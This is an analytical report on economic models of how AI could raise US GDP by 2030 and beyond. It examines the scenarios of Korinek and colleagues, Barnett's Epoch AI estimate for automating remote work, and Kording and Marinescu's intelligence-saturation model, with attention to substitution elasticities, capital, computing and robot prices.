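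The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and US GDP without AI would be about $33.6 trillion in 2030. In dollars, the modest scenario then needs about $2.7 trillion of extra capital, or a little under $800 billion a year from mid-2026. That is close to the $880 billion annual rate that Federal Reserve staff project for data center-related investment by the end of 2027. The substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion a year, and the extreme one about $19 trillion, roughly half of what the country would produce. Even at ε = 1, the extreme scenario needs about $11 trillion a year.

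Foreign investors could pay for part of this, and cheaper chips could reduce the cost, though the model can't show by how much because it treats all capital as one good. Even so, the United States seems unlikely to add that much capital by 2030. If it added less, GDP would rise by less than 32 percent even if AI became as capable and widely used as the extreme scenario assumes.

Building data centers and power plants is physical work, so the robotics lag also limits how fast capital can grow. The model leaves this out because its supply of capital depends only on the rental price, not on the number of electricians or the wait for gas turbines.

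### Why faster research adds so little

AI also speeds up research in the model, but by 2030 this hardly affects GDP. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas, which determines how productive workers are at every task, is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. It grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent.

One reason is that AI increases research by making GDP larger. The country spends a preset share of GDP on research, 3.5 percent in 2024 and slightly more each year. A 5 percent gain in GDP from AI means 5 percent more research, which raises TFP growth from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent.

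Ideas also accumulate slowly and get harder to find. A permanent 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35 percent. The extreme scenario's research budget is about 32 percent larger in 2030, which would make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger, but only after decades.

The size of the research boost matters much more than the diminishing returns. By the same equation, ten times as much research for three years would make the stock of ideas about 32 percent larger. Research is mostly cognitive work, so AI could plausibly take over a larger share of it than of the whole economy, but the model doesn't include this difference. A tenfold increase may still be too much to expect, because many fields depend on experiments that people have to do by hand.

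Korinek and colleagues also leave out the ways research could speed up AI itself. In their model, new ideas make people more productive at everything they do but do not automate any task or increase the gain from using AI. Any self-improvement by AI systems has to be included in the model's inputs from the start. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement, so Korinek and colleagues are assuming, rather than modeling, the development that would matter most for that scenario. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought it might be too low.

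Korinek also co-wrote a paper that includes these feedbacks, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model, research sectors make one another more productive, and higher output pays for more research. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation advances fast enough. The two Korinek papers reach opposite conclusions about research because their models include different feedbacks.

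The model also leaves out any improvements AI makes to machines that were already doing some tasks in ordinary production before 2024. For example, better control software for existing factories would add to growth without any new robots.

### Robots and the 2030 cutoff

Korinek and colleagues assume that robotics does not advance rapidly before 2030, and they end their scenarios in that year largely because of this assumption. The robotics lag in their model is at least three and a half years, and they don't estimate when it would end. A lag of that length is easier to defend than the ten years implicit in Acemoglu's calculation. Even if someone demonstrated a capable general-purpose robot in 2027, manufacturers would struggle to build enough by 2030 to do much of the country's physical work.

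The extreme scenario already shows a bottleneck in physical work. Wages in the occupations that AI doesn't touch rise 33.6 percent above where they would be without AI, because growth in the rest of the economy increases demand for what those workers do.

So far, though, the scarcity of physical work reduces output only slightly. With full employment, the extreme scenario's GDP gain would be about 43 percent at σ = 0.5. Raising σ to 1, so that cheap cognitive work makes up more easily for scarce physical work, would increase the gain to about 50 percent. Changing ε has a much larger effect, so at this stage the economy's ability to add capital limits growth more than the difficulty of substituting cognitive for physical work does.

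The bottleneck limits growth only weakly, for two reasons. First, AI makes the work it does only 2.2 times as productive, so cognitive work is still far from free. Second, the other inputs also grow. The ceiling of 1.6 times current output, calculated earlier for this share of cognitive work, assumes everything else stays fixed, but in this model new capital and workers leaving office jobs both raise it. Both would matter even more after 2030 if AI took over the rest of cognitive work while people still did the physical work.

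### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and turned the answers into inputs for the model. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-worthy discovery. They also estimated how widely people would use AI at work, how much time it saves, how often it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs.

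Fifty-two percent of respondents expect AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, but 40 percent think it never will.

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 survey respondents who answered all five questions about 2030. The respondents did not predict GDP themselves. The median result is GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and growth of 5.3 percent a year, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranges from 3 to 10 percent.

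This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The question about time savings concerned today's AI, but the model uses the answers as the gain in 2030. Expectations about capabilities also depend heavily on how the question is framed. Answers about the list of eight tasks imply that the typical cognitive worker expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, the same group put the figure at 27 percent. At the lower figure, AI could do about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, slightly less than in the modest scenario.

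The public also expects people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it can do. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, similarly expects AI to improve very quickly but spread more slowly than people assume, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026).

### Who buys the extra output

The model works out how much the economy can produce and assumes that people buy all of it. In the extreme scenario, layoffs would cause many households to spend less, which could lead to further layoffs elsewhere. Nolan points out that the model omits this effect. Nolan also reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade, partly because demand might not keep up. The model also omits the boost that spending on data centers gives to demand.

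University of Cambridge economist Diane Coyle raised a more basic objection in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, published in December 2026. She criticizes economic studies of AI, using these scenarios as her example, for estimating how much productivity will rise without asking what the higher productivity is for. Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting unmet needs, so a problem that technology has solved stops contributing to it. Printing and electricity transformed the economy, yet printing now accounts for 0.5 percent of UK GDP and electricity generation for about 2 percent. She expects cheap cognitive work to shrink in the same way, while human relationships and trust become more valuable.

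The model already includes part of this argument, because with σ at 0.5 a task's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, as printing's did. But the model doesn't show whether people would want the particular things that AI makes abundant.

The extreme scenario's equations imply that once all displaced workers have found new jobs, people buy about twice as much of the cognitive work that AI has automated and 39 percent more of what the untouched occupations produce. The 39 percent increase is easy to imagine, since many people would like better housing or more help caring for their parents. It is less clear that they would want twice as many contract reviews, advertisements and market reports. If they didn't, automating that work would still free the people who used to do it, but GDP would grow more slowly than the model projects.

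## Epoch AI's estimate for automating all remote work

Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does less than half of cognitive work by 2030. In a 2025 analysis published by Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett assumed that AI does all cognitive work while people still do all physical work. He concluded that US output would roughly double in the most pessimistic case and would more likely grow tenfold or more. If a tenfold rise took ten years, growth would average more than 25 percent a year.

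The result depends on the share of work that is remote and the elasticity of substitution σ between remote and physical work. Barnett measured the share with a language model and inferred σ from the pandemic and from studies of wages. The result is more sensitive to σ than to the share, but the evidence for σ is much weaker.

### Which tasks are remote

Work counts as cognitive in this analysis if someone could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. Barnett looked for such work in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 900 occupations into nearly 19,000 tasks. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to label each task as remote or in-person based on its description, then checked a small random sample by hand. The model labeled about 34 percent of tasks as remote.

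Far fewer occupations are entirely remote. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations, and the top three are all remote in only 18 percent. A single in-person task disqualifies an occupation, and most occupations have at least one. An architect, for example, draws plans at a computer but also visits building sites. Remote tasks do cluster in the same occupations to some extent. If they were distributed at random, only about 0.5 percent of occupations would have five out of five.

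Barnett suggests that Dingel and Neiman's larger figure, 37 percent of jobs, reflects the looser standards of the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally want in person.

Well over half of the remote tasks probably belong to occupations that also include in-person ones, so some labor could move into physical work without workers changing jobs. If AI produced an architect's drawings, for example, the architect could spend the extra time on building sites.

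Language models agree with people on how to label tasks about as often as people agree with each other. *Working with AI* (2025) used the newer GPT-5 to judge whether each O*NET task requires touching or moving objects or people. Of 200 tasks, one human annotator agreed with the model on 183 and another on 184, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 181.

The wording of the question makes a bigger difference. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used GPT-4o to select tasks that people can complete on a computer, in occupations that mainly involve computer use. The paper kept 54 percent of O*NET tasks, even though the model wrongly dropped some occupations, such as nursing. A task can pass this test and still not be remote. For example, a hotel receptionist checks guests in on a computer but has to be at the desk.

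The 34 percent figure is also a share of tasks, whereas the growth formula uses a share of income. The jobs that Dingel and Neiman classified as remote pay about 24 percent more than average. If remote tasks earn the same premium, they account for about 42 percent of labor income.

### A hundred times as much remote labor

Barnett uses the same CES function as the restaurant example, with remote labor R in place of recipes and physical labor N in place of cooking:

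Y = A[α·R^ρ + (1 − α)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is 0.34, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. AI workers add to R. In Barnett's scenario, they multiply R by 100 to 1,000, half of the displaced remote workers move to physical work, and the other half produce nothing. Of every 100 workers, 34 were remote, so 17 move and physical labor rises from 66 to 83, or by 26 percent.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and a hundredfold increase in R gives

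Y/Y₀ = 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.258) = 1.89

Barnett published charts for σ = 0.5 and σ = 10. The figures below are this report's own calculations, using his function at four values of σ. The growth rates are for the hundredfold case.

| σ | Output with 100 times the remote labor | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years | Output with 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 6.6% | 2.2% | 1.9 times |
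| 1 | 5.6 times | 18.7% | 5.9% | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 38.5% | 11.5% | 241 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 41.2% | 12.2% | 303 times |

The model compares the economy before and after automation, but doesn't specify how long the change takes or how long robotics would lag behind. The choice between 10 and 30 years is therefore a separate assumption. Spreading the gain over 30 years makes sense only if robots remain unable to do physical work for that long. Barnett notes that progress in robotics would raise the growth rate further, as would growth from sources other than AI.

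At σ = 0.5, output has almost reached its ceiling, so another tenfold increase in remote labor adds less than 1 percent. How many people move to physical work matters far more. Output would rise 1.5-fold if nobody moved and 2.3-fold if everybody did. If half the workers moved and remote work's share of income were 42 percent, output would rise 2.1-fold.

A tenfold gain is possible with σ far below 10. If remote labor increases a hundredfold, σ = 1.34 is enough, and if it increases a thousandfold, σ = 1 is more than enough. So the evidence only has to show that remote and physical work are substitutes and remain so as remote work becomes extremely plentiful.

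### The shift to remote work in 2020

Barnett's main evidence for a high σ is the spring of 2020, when about a third of US workers switched to working from home. He argues that output would have collapsed if remote work were a poor replacement for in-person work. By his figures, GDP fell 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected.

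Suppose 5 of every 100 workers were remote before the pandemic and another 33 became remote. Under the same CES function, output should then fall 32 percent at σ = 0.5, 26 percent at σ = 1, 11 percent at σ = 4 and 5 percent at σ = 10. The actual fall suggests that σ is 4 or more.

Official data show a slightly larger fall than Barnett's 9.2 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) reported that GDP shrank at an annual rate of 31.4 percent in the second quarter, after 5 percent in the first. Annual rates show what would happen if a quarter's decline continued for a year, so GDP actually fell by about 10 percent over the two quarters.

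Much of that fall happened because people stopped working altogether, as Barnett also argues. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output down 11.2 percent, hours worked down 13.6 percent from 2019* (2020) reports that business output fell 12.4 percent over the same two quarters while hours worked fell 14.5 percent. Output per hour therefore rose 2.4 percent during the largest change in working habits in decades. When Barnett fitted the function to US data since 2008, he got σ = 12.9, though he warns that the exact value is unreliable.

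The estimate's weak point is that it uses two definitions of "remote." The 34 percent figure counts a task as remote if someone could do it from home, while the pandemic calculation counts it only if someone is actually doing it from home. An accountant who moved from an office to home in March 2020 kept doing the same task, which GPT-4o would have labeled remote both before and after the move. Under the first definition, the move changed neither R nor N, so it provides no evidence about how well accounting can substitute for bricklaying.

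Output fell steeply where work required people to be present. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that restaurants and bars, outpatient health care and air travel led the declines in private services, while finance and insurance grew. AIER, a US economic research institute, reported annualized declines of 93.5 percent in recreation services and 81.2 percent in food services and accommodations, which means recreation shrank by about half that quarter and food and lodging by about a third. These industries also have low output per hour, so their decline by itself raised average output per hour for the work that remained.

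*The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2023) directly estimates how well home and office work replace each other, and its estimate is also lower than Barnett's. It puts the elasticity of substitution between full days at home and days at the office at 3.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.002 to 6.105. It also reports that before the pandemic very few people who worked full days at home did so every day, which suggests that home and office days are useful for different things. The estimate covers only occupations in which people can telecommute, so it also excludes physical jobs such as bricklaying.

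Davis and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the smooth switch to working from home. For days worked at home to quadruple, as surveys suggested they would, the productivity of home work relative to office work had to rise by 48 percent for low-skilled workers and 82 percent for high-skilled ones. They think it rose because everyone adopted the technology at once, and a video call is more useful when colleagues and clients have the software too. Barnett's function keeps the relative productivity of the two kinds of work fixed, so using it would make such an improvement look like easy substitution.

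Barnett considers another explanation, that output may have held up because a very large share of work could always have been done remotely, and people had been going to the office for a small gain in productivity. He argues that the distinction hardly matters, because AI could then take over more work and the effect on GDP would still be very large.

The reply is right about the direction but wrong about the size. Suppose half of all work is remote and σ is 0.5. Output then triples, which over a decade is growth of 11 percent a year. That is well above any US growth rate since the Second World War, but for output to rise tenfold at the same σ, remote work would have to make up 75 percent of the total, more than double GPT-4o's estimate. Barnett also acknowledges that GDP statistics may have missed a loss of quality in 2020, for instance when doctors saw patients by video.

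### Evidence from skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett also looks at how easily employers replace skilled workers with unskilled ones, since remote work is more mental than physical and college graduates do much of it. He cites a review of 682 estimates of this elasticity of substitution from 72 studies. Most of the estimates fall between 1 and 3, but the review put the true value closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favor certain results. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2.

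The same four economists had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) collected 729 estimates with an average of 1.9 and corrected them to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States. In Barnett's scenario with 100 times the remote labor, output rises 2.3- to 4.4-fold with the 2021 range and 17- to 26-fold with the 2024 range of 2 to 4.

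The results are so unstable because most studies don't estimate σ directly. They measure how much the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers narrows when skilled workers become more common, which gives 1/σ. A value of 0.5 means σ = 2, 0.1 means σ = 10, and a value near zero means σ is very large. In 2021, Havranek and colleagues looked for bias in σ and concluded that the literature left out too many small values. In 2024, they looked for bias in 1/σ and concluded that published values were too large, which would make σ too small.

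Even a small error in 1/σ therefore matters a lot. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Skilled and Unskilled Labor In Developing Countries* (Behar, 2023) describes a 2022 version of the review in which correcting for publication bias raised the average σ to 10. Correcting for estimation errors lowered it to 3.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval about 18 wide.

Behar proposes another way to interpret the same wage data. When skilled workers become more common, firms adopt more technology that suits them, which supports their wages. In Behar's model, a wage gap that doesn't respond to the supply of skills implies σ = 2, whereas the usual method would imply an infinite σ. Behar estimates values at or just above 2 for developing countries, and 1.7 to 1.8 in Latin American data when wages take time to adjust. These estimates are lower than Barnett's preferred value but still above the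 1.34 that a tenfold gain requires.

A bigger problem is that education is a poor proxy for remote work. Surgeons and dentists are highly educated but work with their hands, while many call center workers have no degree and could work from home. Skilled and unskilled workers can also replace each other partly because a graduate is physically able to wait tables or drive a van. Some of the substitution in the wage data therefore depends on physical abilities that software lacks, so σ should be lower for AI than for graduates.

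Barnett bases the lower bound in his pessimistic case on the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods. Studies often set it at about 0.5, even though nothing else can feed a starving person, because people with more money buy better food. He reasons that remote and physical work can hardly be worse substitutes than that. But 0.5 is not a true lower bound, because the elasticity for food describes consumers' preferences, and production can be less flexible than consumption. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for tasks. At that value, a hundredfold increase in remote labor raises output only 1.5-fold, or 4.2 percent a year over ten years.

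### Substitution at extreme ratios

None of this evidence comes from an economy like the one in the scenario. The US economy now has about half as much remote labor as physical labor. If remote labor increased a hundredfold and half the displaced workers moved into physical work, the economy would have 41 times as much remote labor as physical labor.

A σ that is high today could fall a lot before the economy reached that point. Suppose a health service offers video consultations and clinic visits, and patients like them equally. A video consultation takes nine minutes of remote work and one minute of physical work, perhaps for a courier to deliver medicine. A clinic visit takes one minute of remote work and nine minutes of physical work. With 34 minutes of remote work and 66 minutes of physical work, the service can provide three video consultations and seven clinic visits.

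If remote labor becomes somewhat more plentiful, the service replaces clinic visits with video consultations. Each extra remote minute makes up for exactly one physical minute, so an economist studying the service would conclude that the two are perfect substitutes. That estimate implies that 3,400 remote minutes and 83 physical minutes would yield 348 consultations. The service can provide only 83, because each consultation still needs a minute of physical work and there are no clinic visits left to replace. Output rises 8.3-fold instead of 35-fold, and any remote labor beyond 22 times the original amount goes unused.

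The whole economy has more ways to adapt than this health service, including some nobody has invented yet. But the example shows that σ can be infinite within the observed range of ratios and zero beyond it, and neither the pandemic nor the wage studies could detect the change.

Prices give another reason to doubt that σ could stay at 10. At that value, the formula implies that a hundredfold increase in remote labor would lower its price relative to physical labor by only 35 percent. An hour of remote work worth $50 before automation would still be worth about $45, so a law firm would have to value its hundredth digital lawyer almost as highly as its first human one. Goods that become a hundred times more plentiful rarely keep nine tenths of their value. At σ = 0.5, the same hour would be worth about 2 cents, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

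### Capital, computing and research

The production function contains only labor. A standard way to add capital is to give it a fixed 40 percent of income. If the stock of buildings, machines and vehicles stayed the same, the 31-fold gain at σ = 10 would shrink to about 8-fold, and the 1.9-fold gain at σ = 0.5 to about 1.5-fold. The original gains hold only if capital grows as fast as output. Barnett's optimistic case therefore implicitly assumes about 31 times as much capital, which an economy with only 26 percent more physical labor would have to build and install.

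Digital workers also need computers, which the function treats as free. Barnett estimates in a footnote that ten billion digital workers, each using 10^14 operations per second around the clock, would need roughly 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full efficiency. He thinks chip production could reach that scale in the early 2030s. The United States employs about 160 million people, so a hundredfold increase in its remote labor would mean about 5.4 billion digital workers and 136 million chips. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 95 gigawatts, about a fifth of the country's average electricity use, though newer chips do more work per watt. A thousandfold increase would require ten times as many chips.

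The cost of computing matters more when σ is high. At σ = 0.5, 13 times as much remote labor already raises output 1.8-fold, so a shortage of chips would limit growth only slightly. At σ = 10, output rises almost in proportion to the number of digital workers, so the economy could grow only about as fast as people could build chip factories, power plants and data centers, which is mostly physical work.

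The estimate is too low because it leaves out research. The CES function has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input exactly doubles output. Barnett regards this as conservative, because larger populations have historically also produced more new technology, and much research is remote work that AI would do. At a low σ, this could be the most important omission, since discoveries that made physical work more productive would keep raising the ceiling on output. *GATE* (2025), a larger Epoch AI model, adds the effect of research on productivity, along with the growth of computing power and the investment that pays for it.

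## Kording and Marinescu's model of a fast digital sector and a slow physical sector

Barnett's production function contains two kinds of labor and no machines. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, add two kinds of capital: AI, which grows as fast as computing, and ordinary buildings and equipment, which hardly grow. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labor economist, wrote the paper to reconcile the very different forecasts common in their fields. The Brookings Institution published it.

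Kording and Marinescu conclude that output has a ceiling that more AI cannot raise, and they present this as a middle position between a singularity and business as usual. Their published parameter values, however, put the ceiling at 6 to 18 times the starting output, which would mean growth of 20 to 34 percent a year if the economy reached it in ten years. Using income data instead lowers the ceiling to between 2.4 and 3 times the starting output.

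### Surgery and teaching as physical work

Work belongs to the intelligence sector if someone can do it virtually and to the physical sector if not, however much thought it takes. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical work because someone has to be there. Marinescu says in a June 2026 podcast interview, *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, that online teaching can be useful but is a different product from teaching in person.

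The paper's data don't follow this boundary closely. Kording and Marinescu put 30 percent of workers in the physical sector, based on a survey question about whether a job requires using feet or legs. As a check, they note that manual occupations receive 30 percent of all earnings. But that figure is calculated with every teacher, doctor and nurse classed as a cognitive worker. Moving education and health care professionals to the physical side, where most of them belong under the paper's own definition, raises the physical share of earnings to 46 percent.

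### Two sectors in one production function

The model has two layers. The upper one is the CES function from the restaurant example, with physical output P and intelligence output I in place of cooking and recipes:

Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Each sector's output comes from a second function that combines capital and labor. In the physical sector these are machines and buildings, Kₚ, and the people who work with them, Lₚ:

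P = [a·Kₚ^ρ + (1 − a)·Lₚ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The intelligence sector combines AI capital, Kᵢ, with human labor, Lᵢ:

I = [α^(1−q)·Kᵢ^q + (1 − α)^(1−q)·Lᵢ^q]^(θ/q)

Here α is the fraction of intelligence tasks that AI does, and q depends on how well those tasks can substitute for one another. Kording and Marinescu describe Kᵢ as effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The exponent θ allows for diminishing returns, so at θ = 0.94, doubling both AI and labor multiplies I by 1.92.

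AI can therefore expand by taking over more tasks, which raises α and displaces workers, or by increasing in quantity for the tasks it already does, which raises Kᵢ. Displaced workers move to the physical sector at no cost, and once α reaches 1, everyone works there.

| Parameter | Baseline | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between the two sectors (σ) | 0.6 | Capital and labor in US manufacturing |
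| Weight on physical output (τ) | 0.20 | Illustration |
| Weight on capital in the physical sector (a) | 0.70 | Illustration |
| Physical capital (Kₚ) | 1.38 | Capital-labor ratio of 4.6 |
| Elasticity between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Estimates for similar traded goods |
| Returns to scale in intelligence (θ) | 0.94 | Professional services firms |
| AI capital at the start (Kᵢ) | 9 | Large enough to make AI abundant |

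Total labor is 1. Kording and Marinescu chose the two illustrative weights because they make wages rise and then fall, which is the paper's main subject.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu define intelligence saturation as the tendency of the marginal return to intelligence to approach zero when physical inputs stay constant. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they illustrate it with a baseball batter. A batter with a better brain predicts the ball's path more accurately, but even one with a perfect brain can't hit a ball that is out of reach.

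The result follows from the upper function. One more unit of intelligence adds (1 − τ)·(Y/I)^(1−ρ) to output. At σ = 0.6, ρ is −0.67, so once Y has nearly stopped rising, each doubling of I cuts the value of a further unit to less than a third. After full automation, I equals Kᵢ^θ, and as AI capital grows without limit, output approaches the same kind of ceiling as in the restaurant:

Y(limit) = τ^(1/ρ)·P

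Diminishing returns within the intelligence sector don't change this ceiling. With a lower θ, the economy needs more AI to get close to it. As before, the ceiling exists only if σ is below 1.

### How high the ceiling is

If everyone works in the physical sector, the baseline values give P = 1.24. The factor τ^(1/ρ) is 0.2^(−1.5), or 11.2, so the ceiling is 11.2 × 1.24, or 13.9.

For comparison, the model's output is 0.75 with no tasks automated. Kording and Marinescu suggest that information technology may already have automated about 14 percent of intelligence tasks, since routine jobs fell from 49 percent of cognitive jobs in 1976–1989 to about 35 percent in 2018. At that share (α = 0.14), output is 2.33.

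The rise in output from 0.75 to 2.33 means that automating the first 14 percent of tasks tripled output. No study of the computer era finds an effect close to that size, so something is wrong with the scale. The likely cause is the weight of 0.20 on physical output, which results in the intelligence sector receiving 63 percent of all income at α = 0.14. In the real economy, if labor receives 60 percent of GDP and intelligence workers receive 70 percent of that, their share is 42 percent.

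Income shares can replace the illustrative weights, as in the ceiling formula from the first section. Suppose that σ is 0.6 in both places, that the 40 percent of GDP not paid to labor goes to physical capital, and that all displaced workers move to physical work.

| Starting point | Ceiling relative to start | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published values, nothing automated | 18.4 times | 33.8% | 10.2% |
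| Published values, 14% automated | 6.0 times | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Income shares, physical work earns 30% of pay | 3.0 times | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Income shares, physical work earns 46% of pay | 2.4 times | 9.0% | 2.9% |

The last two rows are better guides to the real economy. Part of the gain they show comes from former office workers who take up physical work, rather than directly from AI. If none of them switched to physical work, the ceilings would be 2.3 and 1.8 times current output.

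### What happens while AI capital doubles

Kording and Marinescu ran two kinds of simulation. In one, they hold AI capital at 9 while AI takes over more and more tasks. Output rises from 0.75 to 4.4, well short of the ceiling, because a fixed stock of AI has to cover all intelligence tasks.

In the other, AI capital doubles every 6 or every 24 months, and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. Kording and Marinescu plot only wages for these runs, but the same equations also determine output. The table compares output in these runs with output at the start, when AI does nothing.

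| AI capital doubles every | σ between sectors | Output after 5 years | After 10 years | Growth in year 6 | Growth in year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 18 times | 18.4 times | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| 24 months | 0.6 | 11 times | 15 times | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 24 months | 1.33 | 32 times | 143 times | 34% | 35% |

The model's gains in the first five years are too large, for the reason already given, so the later years are more informative. When the sectors are complements and AI grows fast, economic growth nearly stops as soon as automation is complete. If AI grows more slowly, the same total gain is spread over a longer period, so the economy is still growing faster than usual in the tenth year. When the sectors are substitutes, output keeps growing explosively for as long as AI capital keeps doubling.

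After full automation, reaching 90 percent of the ceiling takes surprisingly little AI, about 84 times the starting amount. That is 6.4 doublings, which take a little over three years at the fast rate and almost thirteen at the slow one.

A ceiling therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth for a few years, as *Explosive growth from AI automation* also points out. An economy that reached even the lower ceilings of 2.4 and 3 times in five years would grow by 19 to 25 percent a year. But most office workers would have to learn physical jobs in those five years, and Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that they leave out the cost of such moves.

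Wages can rise and then fall as automation proceeds. More AI makes physical workers more valuable, but displaced workers also crowd into physical jobs, where equipment is limited. Wage growth may slow once about a third of cognitive tasks are automated, according to *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Penn SP2's summary of Marinescu's comments to Business Insider. The fall in wages depends on AI capital staying fixed. If AI capital instead doubles every 6 or 24 months, wages rise throughout and then level off when the sectors are complements. When the sectors are substitutes, wages fall before automation is complete but can later grow without limit.

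### Where the elasticity of 0.6 comes from

Nobody has directly measured how well intelligence output replaces physical output. Kording and Marinescu use an estimate of 0.6 for capital and labor in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labor the intelligence input. But much factory labor is physical by their own definition. A welder and a welding machine both belong to the physical sector, and they also use 0.6 for capital and labor within that sector. The estimate is weak evidence about whether software can replace either the welder or the machine.

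The results depend heavily on this number. Kording and Marinescu test values of ρ from −1 to −0.1, which correspond to σ from 0.5 to about 0.9. If physical work earns 30 percent of pay, the ceiling is 2.3 times current output when ρ is −1 and about 300 times when ρ is −0.1. Kording notes in *Intelligence saturation* that other parameters in the paper's online tool can produce a singularity or almost no effect.

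Schools provide some evidence that the two sectors are complements. US districts that taught remotely during the pandemic had significantly worse results than those that kept classrooms open. Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the same period because GDP fell less than economists had expected. The two findings are compatible because accounting moved online more easily than teaching small children did, and an economy-wide σ averages over both.

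A host of the podcast on which Marinescu appeared made a good objection: if intelligence and physical work were complements, a large increase in intelligence should have reduced its share of income. Americans have become far more educated over the past 50 years, yet educated workers' share of income has risen. Marinescu replied that capital's share has also risen, partly because of information technology. This doesn't answer the objection, because the model puts computers in the intelligence sector, so a rising share for them would also point to substitution. Jones and Tonetti's finding that information technology's share of business income has fallen since 2000 is better evidence that the two are complements.

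### Physical capital and the price of robots

The model never lets machines take over physical tasks, and it holds physical capital fixed while AI capital doubles. Kording and Marinescu defend this as an approximation. US capital input grew 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024 and the labor force grows by less than 1 percent a year, while the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. According to their article for general readers, manufacturing construction projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete.

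Holding physical capital fixed is reasonable for a five-year simulation but not for a 30-year one. If physical capital grew 3.4 percent a year, the ceiling of 3.0 times current output would rise to 3.9 times after 10 years and 6.6 times after 30. Output growth would average 6.5 percent a year over the 30 years instead of 3.7, though some of the growth in capital would have happened without AI.

Kording and Marinescu also argue that robots get cheaper far more slowly than AI. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, in 2015 dollars, and that the decline is slowing considerably. Their source is the investment firm ARK, whose 2025 figures were forecasts. In an earlier ARK analysis, *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, Korus (2017) expected a price below $11,000 by 2025. The consulting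 firm BCG, by contrast, expected prices to level off and forecast about $24,000, which Korus argued was far too conservative.

Measured prices are now available for most of that period. The consulting firm EY quotes earlier figures from ARK. The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025) gives average revenue per robot. Another estimate divides the $16.7 billion market value in the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) by the 542,076 installations in its *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). For North America, Robotics 24/7's *A3* (2026) reports the number and value of orders.

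| Year | Average price of an industrial robot | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | $47,000 | ARK, quoted by EY |
| 2018 | $31,100 | The Robot Report |
| 2022 | $23,000 | ARK, quoted by EY |
| 2024 | $25,600 | The Robot Report |
| 2024 | about $31,000 | IFR |
| Early 2026, North America | about $60,000 | Robotics 24/7 |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation. In 2015 dollars, $25,600 is about $19,000, so Kording and Marinescu have the current level about right. The flattening is harder to find in the data. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so The Robot Report's series fell by a third in real terms. That is nearly 7 percent a year, compared with an average of about 5 percent a year for the drop from $100,000 to $20,000 over thirty years.

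An older BCG study found that installing and programming a spot-welding robot cost about $46,000, down from $81,000 a decade earlier, and that sensors, safety barriers and other equipment typically cost more than the robot itself. BCG also estimated that robots' performance improved by about 5 percent a year. Together with the fall in price, that means the cost of a given amount of robot work has dropped by perhaps 10 percent a year. A price that halves every six months drops by 75 percent a year, so Kording and Marinescu's main comparison holds even though the flattening does not.

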